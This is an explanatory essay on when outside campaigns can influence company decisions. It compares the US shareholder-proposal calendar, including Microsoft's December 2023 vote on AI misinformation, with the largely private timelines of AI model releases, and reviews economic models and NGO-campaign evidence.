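# When outside campaigns change company decisions: shareholder votes, corporate restructurings and AI model releases

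## When are shareholder votes and model releases decided?

A corporate campaign is an organised effort by outsiders to make a named company change a policy, product or plan. The outsiders may be a charity, a trade union, a pension fund or a few individuals. Their methods range from private letters and meetings with executives to boycotts, protests and resolutions on which shareholders vote. *NGO Activism* (Fioretti, Saint-Jean and Smith, 2024) covers 2,512 campaigns that 731 non-governmental organisations (NGOs) launched against 523 companies between 2010 and 2021. Slightly more than half concerned social causes, and the rest concerned the environment. Most of the NGOs appear in the data only once, while a few experienced ones account for a large share of the campaigns.

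Campaigners seem to time their campaigns around shareholder meetings. In the same data, a campaign was five to six times as likely to begin in the week of the target's annual shareholder meeting as in any other week. The meeting is attractive because executives, investors and reporters all attend, and everyone knows the date in advance. The launch of a new model is similarly attractive to groups worried about artificial intelligence.

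A company may announce a result weeks or months after its executives or shareholders have made up their minds. The decision window is the period in which those who decide can still change course without losing more than they would accept. A chief executive can in principle cancel a product launch an hour beforehand, but by then the company has briefed its customers and told its investors, and few executives would throw that away because of a protest outside. When the window falls depends on the kind of decision. Shareholder votes follow a published timetable with legal deadlines, while AI developers mostly keep their release timetables to themselves.

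### The shareholder calendar

A listed company holds an annual general meeting (AGM), where shareholders vote and executives answer questions. Shareholders routinely elect directors, cast an advisory vote on executive pay and choose an auditor. A shareholder can also put a request on the ballot, called a shareholder proposal, which often asks for a report on some risk. In the United States these proposals are usually non-binding, so a board may disregard one even if a majority votes for it.

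The federal basis for shareholder proposals is Rule 14a-8 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the agency that regulates US securities markets. The Congressional Research Service's *The Shareholder Proposal Rule* (2026) explains that public companies must include a proposal in the voting materials they send to shareholders if the sponsor meets the eligibility and procedural requirements and no permitted ground for exclusion applies. An NGO that owns no shares has to find a shareholder willing to file one.

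A sponsor must get a proposal to the company at least 120 days before the anniversary of the previous year's proxy statement, the document in which the company lists every item on the ballot and recommends how to vote. Microsoft began sending out the notices for its 2023 meeting on 19 October, so the deadline for the 2024 meeting was about 21 June. Companies print the next year's deadline in the proxy statement, so a campaigner can look it up about eight months ahead.

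The company then checks the paperwork. If it finds a procedural defect, it has 14 days to tell the sponsor, who then has 14 days to fix it. If the company wants to exclude the proposal, it must notify the SEC at least 80 days before filing its final proxy materials, according to the SEC's *Shareholder Proposals* (2026). For Microsoft, that deadline would fall around the end of July. Companies used to ask SEC staff for a "no-action" reply, an assurance that the staff would not recommend enforcement over the exclusion. The staff stopped giving most of these replies for the season that began in October 2025, according to the SEC's *Updated Statement Regarding the Division of Corporation Finance’s Role* (2026), and stopped responding to the requests altogether on 14 August 2026. A company now excludes a proposal on its own judgement, and a sponsor who disagrees has to go to court or object publicly.

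Meanwhile, the company and the proposal's sponsor can negotiate. If the company offers enough, the sponsor withdraws the proposal before the vote. Outsiders may hear little about this, since there is no vote to report. Yet a withdrawal can be more useful to a campaigner than a good voting result, because it often comes with a commitment from the company, whereas the vote is only advisory. Of 4,477 environmental and social proposals that shareholders filed at large US companies between 2010 and 2021, Fioretti and colleagues count about a third as successes, including withdrawals as well as outright wins. This is a sensible rule of thumb, although it counts a withdrawal as a success even when the sponsor settled for a vague promise.

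The remaining proposals go into the proxy statement, and voting opens. Most votes are proxy votes, which shareholders send in before the AGM, authorising somebody else to cast them there. The meeting comes last. A December AGM takes place more than five months after the deadline for putting anything on the ballot.

### Microsoft's meeting of December 2023

Microsoft's shareholders had up to seven weeks to vote before its 2023 AGM, where one of the proposals was about AI. Those who held shares on 29 September could vote. Microsoft sent notices from 19 October, and its proxy statement urged shareholders to vote promptly by internet, telephone or post (Microsoft, 2023). The meeting took place online on 7 December.

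Nine shareholder proposals were on the ballot at Microsoft's shareholder meeting. Krist Novoselic, a Microsoft shareholder and co-founder of the band Nirvana, presented one on behalf of the investment firm Arjuna Capital and its co-filers. It asked the company to report on the risks of misinformation that its AI systems generate or spread, and on its plans to reduce them. The polls were still open, and anyone who had already voted could change their vote. According to the meeting transcript (Microsoft, 2023), the corporate secretary, Keith Dolliver, replied briefly to the nine presentations, said the "vast majority" of votes had come in before the meeting, and went straight to the preliminary results, which showed that all nine proposals had failed.

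Fioretti and colleagues give Microsoft's 2023 meeting as an example in which shareholders voted more than 85% of eligible shares in advance. The official filing does not quite establish that. Microsoft reported votes on 6.34 billion of 7.43 billion eligible shares, or 85.4%, but this total covers all votes "in person or by proxy", with no separate figure for early votes. At its 2021 meeting, Microsoft (2021) announced that it had already received proxies for more than 85% of eligible shares. The advance figure for 2023 is therefore probably close to 85%, and slightly below the total.

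The exact number doesn't matter much, because the filing shows that the unvoted shares could not have changed the result. The AI proposal received 1.08 billion votes in favour and 4.00 billion against, or 21.16% support. Roughly 1.09 billion shares went unvoted. If Novoselic's speech had persuaded the owners of all those shares to log in and support the proposal, it would still have lost by 4.00 billion to 2.16 billion. A further 1.19 billion shares were "broker non-votes", which count towards attendance but not on contested items, because the owners had given their brokers no instructions. Even with those shares, support would have reached only about 3.35 billion. The proposal could have passed only if shareholders who had already voted against it had changed their votes during the short online meeting.

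A speech on the day can still reach reporters and may help next year's campaign, which is roughly the pattern that Fioretti and colleagues go on to measure. A board may also choose to respond to a proposal that wins a fifth of the vote. But Microsoft's decision about AI misinformation came before even the early voting. The board had settled its position before the proxy statement went out, and in it recommended a vote against all nine proposals. A campaigner who wanted a different recommendation had to persuade the board in the summer or early autumn.

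The meeting also shows how badly the shareholder calendar fits AI product releases. Novoselic complained that Microsoft had rushed out its AI-powered Bing search in February 2023 while investors were urging it to pause. Shareholders voted ten months later, when the public was already using the system, and even a majority could only have asked for a report on it.

This calendar may soon change. On 16 September 2026 the SEC proposed to rescind Rule 14a-8 on the ground that it exceeds the agency's authority. Under *Rescission of Rule 14a-8 and Amendments to Rule 14a-4(c)* (SEC, 2026), state law and companies' own governing documents would determine when a company must include a shareholder proposal. AGMs and early voting would continue, but small investors could no longer rely on a federal right to put a proposal on the ballot, and would have less bargaining power in the months before the vote.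 The rule was still in force at the beginning of December. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce commented on the SEC's plan on 20 November in its *Letter on Rescission of Rule 14a-8’s Federal Regulation* (2026), and on 1 December *Lobby Day*, by the shareholder advocate James McRitchie (2026), gave opponents of rescission arguments to take to Congress.

### From a training run to a release

No regulation sets out the steps for releasing an AI model, but there is a usual order. Executives commit computing power to a training run, and staff begin using the resulting model internally. The company, sometimes with outside specialists, then carries out pre-deployment testing, which checks for dangerous abilities or behaviour before release. Someone reviews the evidence and the safeguards and approves the release. A few customers may get access before the general release. These stages overlap. Engineers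 test a model while it is still in training, and some staff may be using it for their own work while others prepare the launch.

A release decision covers whether to make the model available, to whom, when and with what safeguards. A campaign that cannot prevent a launch might still affect who gets access in the first month or which uses the company blocks.

| Stage | What people inside settle | What outsiders can learn at the time |
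|---|---|---|
| Training | Whether to start the run, when, and with how much computing power | Little, unless executives announce the run or somebody leaks it |
| Internal use | Which staff and automated systems may use the model | Usually nothing; Anthropic promises a public analysis if it judges the risks significantly greater than those it has already analysed |
| Pre-deployment testing | What the model can do and how it behaves | Outside testers know something; others wait for the model card |
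| Review and go-ahead | Whether the safeguards are good enough | Usually nothing until the launch |
| Limited access | Which customers or agencies go first | Those users know; others depend on an announcement |
| General release | The final date, price and restrictions | The announcement and the model card |

A model card is a document in which a developer reports how it tested a model and what it found. Anthropic calls its version a system card. For most outsiders, the card is the first detailed evidence about a model. Developers normally publish it with the model, after the release decision it might have informed.

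### Who gives the go-ahead

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has published unusually specific rules about who decides. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version of 8 July 2026, is a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks. It centres on the Risk Report, an assessment of the dangers of the company's models and of whether the benefits justify them. Internal experts draft the report, colleagues criticise it, and the company will "usually" ask trusted outside experts for comments. The draft and feedback then go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of carrying out the policy. These two make the final decision on whether the assessment is adequate and on any development or deployment plans that depend on it. The officer also approves relevant development and deployment decisions between reports.

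The board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with a say in who sits on the board, ordinarily hear of the decision afterwards. However, both must explicitly approve the Risk Report if a major part of the case for going ahead is that the company's own models add little danger beyond what competitors' models already make unavoidable. Campaigners who write to the directors, like other outsiders, cannot easily tell in advance whether the directors must approve the report or will only receive a copy.

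OpenAI and Google DeepMind assign release decisions differently. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025), an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, and the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates makes the final decision. A board committee oversees the process, and the board can reverse the decision. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (February 2025) is less specific about who decides. When a model reaches one of the framework's thresholds for dangerous capability, an "appropriate corporate governance body" must find the safety case adequate before general release. The framework lists several internal councils as examples. Companies often revise these documents, so campaigners would need to check the current titles before writing to anyone.

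Anthropic has revised its own policy often. It published the first version in September 2023, had reached version 2.2 by May 2025, and then released five versions between 24 February and 8 July 2026. Some of the changes were small, but version 3.0, released in February, made a larger one. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, recounts that the original policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Version 3.0 instead separates what Anthropic plans to do on its own from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic reasons that a developer who stops alone may leave the field to less careful ones.

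The July version still contains two situations in which Anthropic promises to delay as needed. Both concern models that could replace its entire research staff at competitive cost or dramatically accelerate AI progress. In the first, Anthropic has or will soon have such a model, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor that has or will soon have such a model can make a convincing case for safety, and Anthropic has not yet matched them. Outside these situations, delay is optional. In April 2026, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks fit, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, used that freedom in November to postpone a training run. Anthropic can make such a delay without changing its policy, but outsiders have no rule to hold it to.

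### What outsiders find out, and when

Under the frameworks, companies publish some information on a schedule, but the schedule does not follow model releases, which is a problem for campaigners. Anthropic promises a Risk Report every three to six months, covering the state of its models on a date no more than 30 days before publication. A model can be released and widely used between two reports. When Anthropic releases a model that it judges significantly more capable than any whose risks it has already analysed in public, it must provide a separate analysis of that model, but the policy does not set a notice period before the launch.

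Internal use is even harder to follow. Anthropic must publish an analysis within 30 days of concluding that a model in use inside the company could pose significantly greater risks from misaligned behaviour or automated research than any it has publicly analysed. The deadline does not depend on when internal use began. Outsiders cannot see when the company reaches its conclusion, and no deadline applies if it judges that a model falls below this threshold.

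External review looks more promising, because it gives independent people access to nearly everything and lets them publish their views. But the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve the report before sending it to the board and the Trust. Reviewers receive it within a week of that, and Anthropic asks them to comment publicly within 30 days, so their criticism can ordinarily reach the public five weeks after the executives have made their judgement. It may still arrive in time for a board that has to give its approval, or for the next report. Anthropic intends to work towards finishing the review before the board and the Trust consider the report, which would change this timing. A full review is compulsory only when a report covers models above the automated-research threshold and withholds important information, or when the Trust requests one.

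Employees know far more, and earlier. At least 200 of them receive the final Risk Report without redactions, and all staff with regular clearance see a lightly redacted version. They can report suspected breaches of the policy anonymously, and Anthropic has committed not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop them from raising safety concerns in public. So employees outside the executive team, and a smaller number of outside experts invited to comment, may know of a problem while the decision can still be changed.

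Launch dates sometimes leak. In July 2025 The Verge reported that OpenAI was preparing to release GPT-5 in August, and OpenAI released it about two weeks later, on 7 August. Two weeks is probably too little time for a campaign to change the training or the main tests, though it might be enough to argue about safeguards or about who gets access first. A leaked date is also less reliable than an AGM date, because the company hasn't committed to it and can move the launch without explanation. A campaign timed to a leaked date may therefore peak on a day when nothing is released.

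### Governments before and after release

Developers no longer decide release dates alone. A US executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary arrangement under which the federal government can examine the most capable models up to 30 days before release. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls, the rules on which technology may go abroad, to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. They were available again on 1 July. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, published in October 2026 by the law and national security publication Lawfare, concluded that the government had a licensing system in practice.

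This gives campaigners a second set of people to persuade, and possibly a month to do it. But The Information reported in November 2026 that the administration was refusing to release information about how the framework works, so an outsider would struggle to learn that a model had entered the 30-day period. The June episode also shows that a release decision can still be changed after general release, at least by a government with legal powers.

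Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their access to the EU market and fine providers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, The Next Web reported that month. The Commission does not approve each model before release, and its powers are not tied to a launch date, so a complaint with good evidence could still matter months after a model comes out.

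### A public date and a private one

The timing of a company's annual general meeting (AGM) is highly predictable. Fioretti and colleagues compared the month of each company's meeting from one year to the next and found that most companies kept to the same month. Campaigners can work out the filing deadline from a date the company has already published and the voting period from the proxy statement, so they only have to discover how the people involved are thinking. However, the meeting itself, the most visible day, comes after most votes have been cast.

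As with a shareholder vote, the public part of an AI release comes at the end, but outsiders don't have the dates of the earlier steps. Most of the deadlines Anthropic has set itself are counted from events inside the company, such as a finding about an internal model or the delivery of a report to the board. The launch can also move for reasons outsiders never hear, such as a bad test result or a rival's announcement. In October 2023, anyone could use Microsoft's new proxy statement to work out when to file a proposal for the December 2024 meeting. A reader of Anthropic's current policy can learn which two people will judge the risks of its next model, but not in which month.

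## Why would the date of a campaign matter?

A campaigner who knows when a company will decide still needs a reason to think pressure works better before that date than on it. Nobody can change a decision that is already irreversible, but companies can reverse most of their decisions if they accept some loss, and some campaigns succeed before they are fully under way. Economists and political scientists have several explanations for why timing should matter, and these lead to different advice.

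### Threats that work before a protest

Baron (2003), in *Private Politics*, studies conflicts in which people try to impose their will on others without relying on lawmakers or courts. A boycott of a timber company is private politics, while lobbying for a ban on logging is not. Baron and Diermeier (2005), in *Strategic Activism and Nonmarket Strategy*, treat a campaign of this kind as an offer. The group makes a demand, promises a reward if the company agrees and threatens harm if it refuses. The company concedes only if

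profit after conceding + reward ≥ current profit − harm.

Suppose conceding would cost a company $8 million in profit. If the group's praise is worth $1 million and the threatened boycott would cost $7 million, the company is just willing to concede. It ends up $7 million worse off either way, which is why Baron and Diermeier liken a campaign to extortion.

This can work even if the group never holds a protest. The Rainforest Action Network (RAN), an environmental group, wanted home improvement chains to stop selling wood from old-growth forests. After winning over Home Depot, it turned to Lowe's. RAN had data showing that women made most home remodelling decisions, and it prepared advertisements to suit Lowe's customers. Baron and Diermeier report that Lowe's agreed before any of the advertisements ran.

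The Lowe's case suggests that an NGO campaign can work without being public, at least when the company already takes the group seriously, although Fioretti and colleagues write that such campaigns "must be public to be effective". Counts of public campaigns may therefore miss threats that succeed early.

The company has to believe the threat. Baron and Diermeier allow for doubt by multiplying the reward and the harm by the probability that the group can raise the money to deliver them. If the company above put that probability at a half, the reward and the harm together would be worth $4 million against a cost of $8 million, and it would refuse. RAN expected a campaign to last three to five years and cost $1 million a year. It kept up its campaign against two Mitsubishi companies for eight years, although from early on it seemed unlikely to achieve much. Persisting may still have been useful,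 because the next company on RAN's list could see how long it was prepared to go on.

Some companies change their practices before anyone makes a demand. In a worked example by Baron and Diermeier, a company can forestall a campaign with less than half the change that the group would otherwise demand. But the company has to trust the group to leave it alone afterwards. If the group can come back and ask for more, the company would do better to wait.

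A company can also delay its response to a threat to see whether the public supports the campaign. When RAN pressed banks to stop financing environmentally damaging projects, Citigroup held out for three years and JP Morgan Chase for one, while Bank of America conceded immediately. Holding out makes less sense if defeating the campaign takes a long time. If a company needs nine months to defeat a one-year campaign, it has suffered three-quarters of the harm by the time it wins.

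Timing also matters among a campaign's supporters. In the boycott model of Baron (2002), in *Private Politics and Private Policy*, anyone who acts reveals information to everyone else, and so has an incentive to act early to bring others in. This gives supporters a reason to start early even when the company faces no deadline.

### Why conceding becomes more expensive

The date of a threat is not a term in Baron and Diermeier's inequality, so it matters only if it changes what the company would lose by conceding or what the group can do to the company.

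With a new product, the cost of conceding usually rises as the work goes on. Suppose a company expects to spend $100 million on a product and earn $130 million from it. Cancelling at the start costs it the $30 million profit. Once it has spent $80 million, cancelling saves only $20 million and gives up $130 million of revenue, so it costs $110 million. A group that could do $40 million of harm might stop the project in the first month but not in the last. This holds even if executives ignore the money they have already spent, although some probably don't.

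Signed contracts make a delay more expensive, because the company may owe compensation to suppliers and customers. A public announcement raises the cost further. Hendricks and Singhal (1997), in *Delays in New Product Introductions and the Market Value of the Firm*, studied 101 companies that had promised a new product by a certain date and then announced that it would be late. Their market value fell by 5.25% on average, or about $119 million in 1991 dollars. Investors may have been reacting to the technical trouble behind a delay as much as to the delay itself, so a postponement won by campaigners might cost less, though it would still cost more than postponing an unannounced launch.

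The harm a group can do may also rise around a launch, because reporters and customers pay more attention then. If the $40 million of harm became $60 million in launch week, it would still be well below $110 million. But the group could threaten in January to do the damage in June. A company that believed the threat would then compare $60 million of harm with a $30 million cost of conceding. The best date for making a threat can therefore be months before the best date for carrying it out.

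This argument applies best to demands that a company cancel or redesign something. Publishing a report costs about the same in any month, and a product that sells badly becomes cheaper to withdraw.

### Policy windows

Campaigners often talk about "windows" in a different sense, which comes from the political scientist John Kingdon's 1984 study of the US federal government. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) explain in *Multiple streams analysis* that Kingdon separated three things people usually treat as one: attention to a problem, the existence of a workable solution, and policymakers' willingness and ability to adopt it. Major change requires all three at once. The window for this is brief, and most such windows close before anyone uses them.

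Attention can move to a new problem within days, but a solution may take years to work out because experts and officials have to revise it until it is affordable and tolerable to the people who would have to accept it. Advocates therefore prepare their proposals in advance and wait for a problem to attach them to. Attention may even depend on this preparation, since policymakers are more likely to stay interested in a problem if they know somebody has an answer.

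On this view, a protest on a prominent date will achieve little if the organisers have no workable request ready. The best moment may also be one that nobody could have predicted, such as the week after an accident or a change of chief executive. Commons Library's *Assessing and Opening Policy Windows*, a guide for campaigners, notes that only some windows open predictably. *Foreign policy entrepreneurs, policy windows, and 'pragmatic engagement'*, a study of the Obama administration's 2009 change of policy towards Myanmar, argues that windows vary in size and, even when open, may be harder to exploit than the success stories imply.

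It is less clear how well any of this describes a company. Kingdon did borrow from a theory of organisations, the "garbage can" model, in which problems, solutions and decision-makers move separately and sometimes meet. But that model describes organisations whose features, as DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis list them in *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, include unclear preferences and a changing cast of participants. A large company with several rival divisions might fit that description, but not one whose chief executive knows what she wants and can order it quickly. In that company, her willingness matters far more than the public's attention. Cairney and Zahariadis similarly say of governments that the theory seems a less natural fit where one party dominates.

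The theory is also hard to test, because one can explain a success by saying the window was open and a failure by saying it was too small. Its advice about preparation is sensible, but it doesn't help a campaigner choose between acting in March and acting in May.

### Exposure or influence

In version 9 of Fioretti and colleagues' paper, dated 27 January 2026, an NGO chooses each year between campaigning early, while shareholders can still vote, and campaigning on the day of the AGM. Early campaigns can bring influence, and AGM campaigns bring more exposure. The choice depends on how many people have noticed the issue and how capable they think the NGO is.

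Each year, a shareholder group decides whether to file a proposal. Filing is worthwhile if the chance of success multiplied by the value of success is at least the cost of filing. If the group files, it then picks a date. The proposal succeeds or fails, and everyone revises their opinion of the group. A settlement before the meeting counts as a success.

Awareness of the issue starts at zero and follows a simple rule:

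next year's awareness = ρ × this year's awareness + (1 − ρ) × visibility of the campaign.

The number ρ, between 0 and 1, is the share of existing awareness that carries over. An AGM campaign has a visibility of 1, and an early campaign has a lower visibility. Fioretti and colleagues set ρ at 0.5 as an illustration, not an estimate from data. A new group that campaigns on AGM day three years running then reaches awareness of 0.5, 0.75 and 0.875. The first campaign adds 0.5 and the third only 0.125, so AGM day becomes less useful the more often a group has used it. How quickly this happens depends heavily on ρ. If ρ were 0.9, three campaigns would bring awareness to only 0.27, and a group would have reason to keep seeking attention for years.

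Awareness also fades. If the group switched in the fourth year to an early campaign with a visibility of 0.4, awareness would fall from 0.875 to about 0.64.

In the model, a group is also either credible, meaning that it can coordinate investors and keep up pressure, or weak. Outsiders can't tell which, so they assign a probability, π, to the group being credible. They update π by Bayes' rule, which multiplies the odds that the group is credible by how many times likelier the evidence is from a credible group than from a weak one.

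As an illustration, suppose π, the belief that the group is credible, is 0.3, and a proposal backed by an early campaign succeeds 50% of the time if the group is credible and 30% of the time if it is weak. For an observer who considers only the result, a success raises the belief to about 0.42 and a failure lowers it to about 0.23. After an AGM-day campaign the belief stays at 0.3, because the group had no effect on the vote and so the result is no evidence of its credibility.

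Observers also draw conclusions from the date. Fioretti and colleagues choose a formula in which campaigning early counts in favour of a group that is already well known and trusted, but against an obscure one. This formula does not fit well with the rest of the model. When belief in a group is low, credible and weak groups both campaign on AGM day, so by Bayes' rule observers should learn nothing from the date. If Bayes' rule were applied strictly, AGM campaigns could help a new group only by raising awareness.

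### The point at which a group switches

The main result is that a credible group campaigns early only when belief is above a certain threshold, while a weak group always campaigns on AGM day. The threshold falls or stays the same as awareness grows, because an early campaign has more effect on shareholders who have already heard of the issue.

A single-year comparison shows the basic trade-off, though it leaves out the future value of awareness and reputation, which the full model includes. Suppose the exposure from an AGM campaign is worth 10 to the group, and an early campaign gets 40% as much. Going early then loses 6 in exposure. Suppose also that early influence is worth 20 if the group is credible and nothing if it is weak. The expected gain from influence is 20 × π, where π is the believed probability that the group is credible. At π = 0.1 the gain is 2, so the group should choose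 AGM day. At 0.5 it is 10, so the group should go early. The two dates are equally good at 0.3. If greater awareness raised the value of influence from 20 to 24, that threshold would fall to 0.25.

This comparison uses the payoffs in version 8, which Fioretti and colleagues dated 7 January. In that version, the group's gain from an early campaign depends on how credible others think it is, whereas in version 9 it depends on how credible the group actually is. Under version 9, a credible group would compare 6 with the full 20 and campaign early no matter how credible others thought it was. Fioretti and colleagues assume that influence outweighs lost visibility for a credible group at every level of awareness.

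So in version 9, the payoff within any single year gives a credible group no reason to choose AGM day. The threshold has to depend on effects in later years, for instance if awareness gained now makes later campaigns more effective. But the proof in the appendix still relies on influence rising with belief, which the new payoff no longer includes. It also assumes without proof that credibility makes awareness more valuable in the long run. The threshold is plausible, and version 8 gives a clearer reason for it, but version 9 does not quite establish it.

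The older payoffs are also closer to the researchers' plain-language description of their idea. Fioretti, Saint-Jean and Smith (2026) argue in *NGOs Seek Exposure First To Influence Corporate Boardrooms* that shareholders expect an unknown group to be ineffective, so even a well-intentioned early campaign cannot sway their votes. It therefore makes sense for the group to become known first.

If Fioretti and colleagues are right, new groups should cluster around annual general meetings (AGMs) and gain attention without changing that year's result. Groups with a good reputation should campaign earlier and win more votes. AGM campaigns might still lead shareholders to file more proposals the following year. They find patterns of this kind in their data, but they designed the model to reproduce the move from late campaigns to early ones, so that match is weak evidence for the model.

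### What the model takes for granted

Fioretti and colleagues set the influence of AGM-day campaigns to zero in their model, reasoning that most shareholders have already voted. That is reasonable for the vote but less so for the company, whose executives can change a policy the following week because they disliked the headlines. Fioretti and colleagues recognise that public shaming could work this way and look for the effect in their data. If a credible group's AGM campaign had an influence of 8, going early would gain only 12 × π, and the switch in the one-year example would move from 0.3 to 0.5. If it had as much influence as an early campaign, the group would never switch.

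The model also makes the simplifying assumption that weak groups have no influence at any date. Suppose instead that a weak group's early campaign were worth 8, more than the 6 it gives up in visibility. Weak groups would then campaign early too, and an early date would no longer distinguish them from credible ones. Fioretti and colleagues acknowledge that richer models can produce this result. Reputation may also matter less when a group has new evidence. An unknown organisation with a leaked safety report might sway investors who would ignore its opinions.

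In the model, a campaign could work either by informing shareholders or by helping them to act together. If coordination matters, campaigns should work best at companies where ownership is neither very concentrated nor very scattered, because one dominant shareholder doesn't need help coordinating and thousands of tiny ones may each leave the effort to somebody else. Information could matter under any pattern of ownership. Fioretti and colleagues find that campaigns are most effective at companies in the middle range, and conclude that NGOs help scattered shareholders to act together as well as informing them.

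For AI releases, the model's most important assumption is that everyone knows the deadline, so a group can always choose a date before the votes come in. If a company keeps its decision date secret, a group that tries to be early may be too late without realising it. If there is an even chance that the decision is still open, the expected gain from going early in the one-year example falls from 20 × π to 10 × π, and the group should go early only when the belief in its credibility reaches 0.6. Secrecy harms a campaign for exposure much less, because the group can wait for the announcement and then protest. Groups facing a secret deadline therefore have more reason to seek attention, even if they would prefer influence.

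Secrecy also makes it harder for a campaign group to earn a reputation. Observers who see an early campaign fail can't tell whether the group was weak or the executives had already decided. In the earlier Bayesian example, if half of all early campaigns arrived too late to matter, a success would raise the belief from 0.3 to only 0.36 rather than 0.42. A failure would also do less harm, lowering it to 0.27.

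A company that can move its deadline can also decide before a campaign gathers strength, or wait until the campaign group runs short of money. Mitchell (2023), in *Event studies on the market value effects of new product introduction delays*, notes that companies sometimes delay a product deliberately for their own reasons, such as protecting sales of an existing one. A delayed launch therefore doesn't show that a campaign caused the delay.

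A movable date can also help campaigners, because a short postponement is a smaller concession than a cancellation and may do the company little harm before it has announced anything. An executive who expects a campaign might therefore announce a launch date early, to make backing down harder and threats less useful. But an early announcement also gives campaigners a date to plan around.

If a company's deadline is secret or movable, a group could tie its threat to an event rather than a date. It might tell a developer that it will organise a boycott if the company releases a model without outside testing. The group then doesn't need to know the month of the release, but it does need to make the threat before the company decides and remain able to carry it out for as long as the company takes. That is easier for an organisation with RAN's budget and record than for one planning its first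 protest.

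## Do campaigns timed to shareholder votes change the result?

Campaigns in the months before a shareholder vote seem to help more than protests at the meeting, but how much more is very uncertain. Fioretti and colleagues estimate that a campaign two or six months before the vote raises a related proposal's chance of success by about 15 percentage points. They find no such gain from campaigns on the day, which makes sense because most shareholders have voted by then. The 15-point figure is much less certain than this difference in timing, because three weeks before giving it the same researchers had put the gain at 2 or 3 points, and some of their other regressions find no average effect.

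### How the comparison works

The campaign records come from Sigwatch, a consulting firm that tracks NGO activity. Fioretti and colleagues kept only campaigns that criticised a single company by name. They sorted these campaigns and the shareholder proposals into the same 17 topics, such as water, animal welfare and product safety. If an NGO attacked a food company over water use and a shareholder asked that company to report on water in its supply chain, the campaign and the proposal count as related.

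Comparing targeted companies with untargeted ones would be misleading, because campaigners choose their targets. In *Shareholder Activism on Climate Change*, Diaz-Rainey, Griffin and colleagues (2024) studied 944 climate proposals at 343 US companies and found that activists tended to pick larger, more carbon-intensive companies that did less research and development. Such companies might respond to shareholders differently even without an NGO campaign.

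Fioretti and colleagues deal with this through fixed effects, which restrict a comparison to cases that have something in common. A company-by-year fixed effect compares proposals only with others at the same company in the same year. If an oil spill made investors angry enough to support everything on the ballot, that extra support doesn't affect the comparison. An NGO-by-year effect compares only campaigns that the same group ran in the same year, so a growing budget or reputation can't explain the difference between them. A topic-by-month effect removes the influence of surges in public interest in a subject such as plastic waste.

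None of this helps if an NGO chooses the month of its campaign because it has heard that a company is ready to settle. The campaign would then get credit for a concession the company would have made anyway.

Campaigns cluster in the week of the annual general meeting (AGM), but most happen at other times. If a campaign is five to six times as likely to begin in that week as in any other, about a tenth of all campaigns begin then. Fioretti and colleagues write that 24% of campaigns fell on the AGM date, but this looks like an error, because their summary statistics show an average of 3.2 campaigns per NGO, of which 0.24, or about 8%, fell on that date.

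### What a protest on the day brings

New NGOs get attention by timing campaigns to a company's AGM. Fioretti and colleagues compare each NGO's first three campaigns with its later ones. Negative environmental and social news about the target rose clearly when an NGO timed one of its first three campaigns to an AGM, but there was no detectable rise when it did so with later campaigns. The extra coverage companies usually get in AGM week is unlikely to explain the rise, because it should have boosted the later campaigns too.

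Google searches for the NGO also rose after early AGM campaigns, although the main estimates are imprecise. With an alternative method that allows for different campaign start dates, the estimated increase is 58% for an NGO's first campaigns and 33% for later ones.

In these results, an organisation counts as "new" until its fourth recorded campaign. The records begin in 2010, so even an organisation that had been campaigning since the 1970s would count as new at first. The US groups whose tax returns the researchers could find were about 43 years old on average.

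Those tax returns also show more income for groups that were founded after 2000 and campaigned on AGM days. Older groups had no similar gain. But the figures are annual, so the money may have arrived before the campaign. A group that is already growing can also more easily afford to organise a protest at a shareholder meeting.

Customers don't seem to have reacted to the campaigns. Fioretti and colleagues reported a "consumer backlash" after AGM campaigns in the abstract of an early draft, but the current version finds no meaningful change in the targets' quarterly sales, whether or not the campaign coincided with the AGM. Boycott threats could still work, because a threat that succeeds before anybody stops buying, as RAN's did at Lowe's, would also leave sales unchanged.

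AGM campaigns may also lead shareholders to file more proposals. After an established group campaigned around the AGM, the chance of a proposal on the same topic at the next year's meeting rose by about 2 percentage points. A group's first three campaigns were not followed by a significant increase. In their introduction, Fioretti and colleagues attribute the increase to first campaigns, which contradicts their results. Their September 2025 draft put the increase for all groups together at 12 points, although the scale on the accompanying graph went up to only about 2.

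So the groups that gain the most attention from an AGM are not the ones that prompt more proposals. A new group may well gain publicity and funding from the meeting without bringing its issue any closer to a vote.

### Campaigns in the months before

Most of the gain from early campaigns probably comes from settlements. Fioretti and colleagues find that campaigns six months and two months ahead each raised the success rate, which counts withdrawals as well as wins, by about 15 points, a relative increase of 40%. Among proposals that went to a vote, a campaign three months ahead raised average support by nearly 7 points, from 24% to about 31%. A typical proposal would still lose heavily at that level, so extra votes alone could hardly explain the 15-point increase in the success rate.

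The six-month result fits the shareholder calendar well. The deadline for filing proposals for Microsoft's December 2024 meeting was about five and a half months before the meeting, so a campaign launched six months ahead would have begun just before the deadline. At that stage a company can still persuade a shareholder not to file a proposal, or offer something in return for withdrawing one.

Proposals accompanied by campaigns may do better partly because they have stronger sponsors. An NGO and a shareholder may plan a campaign and a proposal together, and a well-organised pair would probably do better than a lone shareholder even if the NGO said nothing in public. The researchers compare proposals at the same company, but they can't see who was working with whom.

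The estimates changed a great deal between the two versions of January 2026.

| | Version of 7 January | Version of 27 January |
|---|---|---|
| Proposals included | All environmental and social proposals | Those with at least one campaign in the year before the AGM |
| Comparison period | Seven to eleven months before the AGM | The month after the AGM |
| Success, campaign six months ahead | +2 points | About +15 points |
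| Success, campaign closer to the AGM | +3 points (one month ahead) | About +15 points (two months ahead) |
| Support among proposals put to a vote | Nearly +2 points (one or three months ahead) | Nearly +7 points (three months ahead) |

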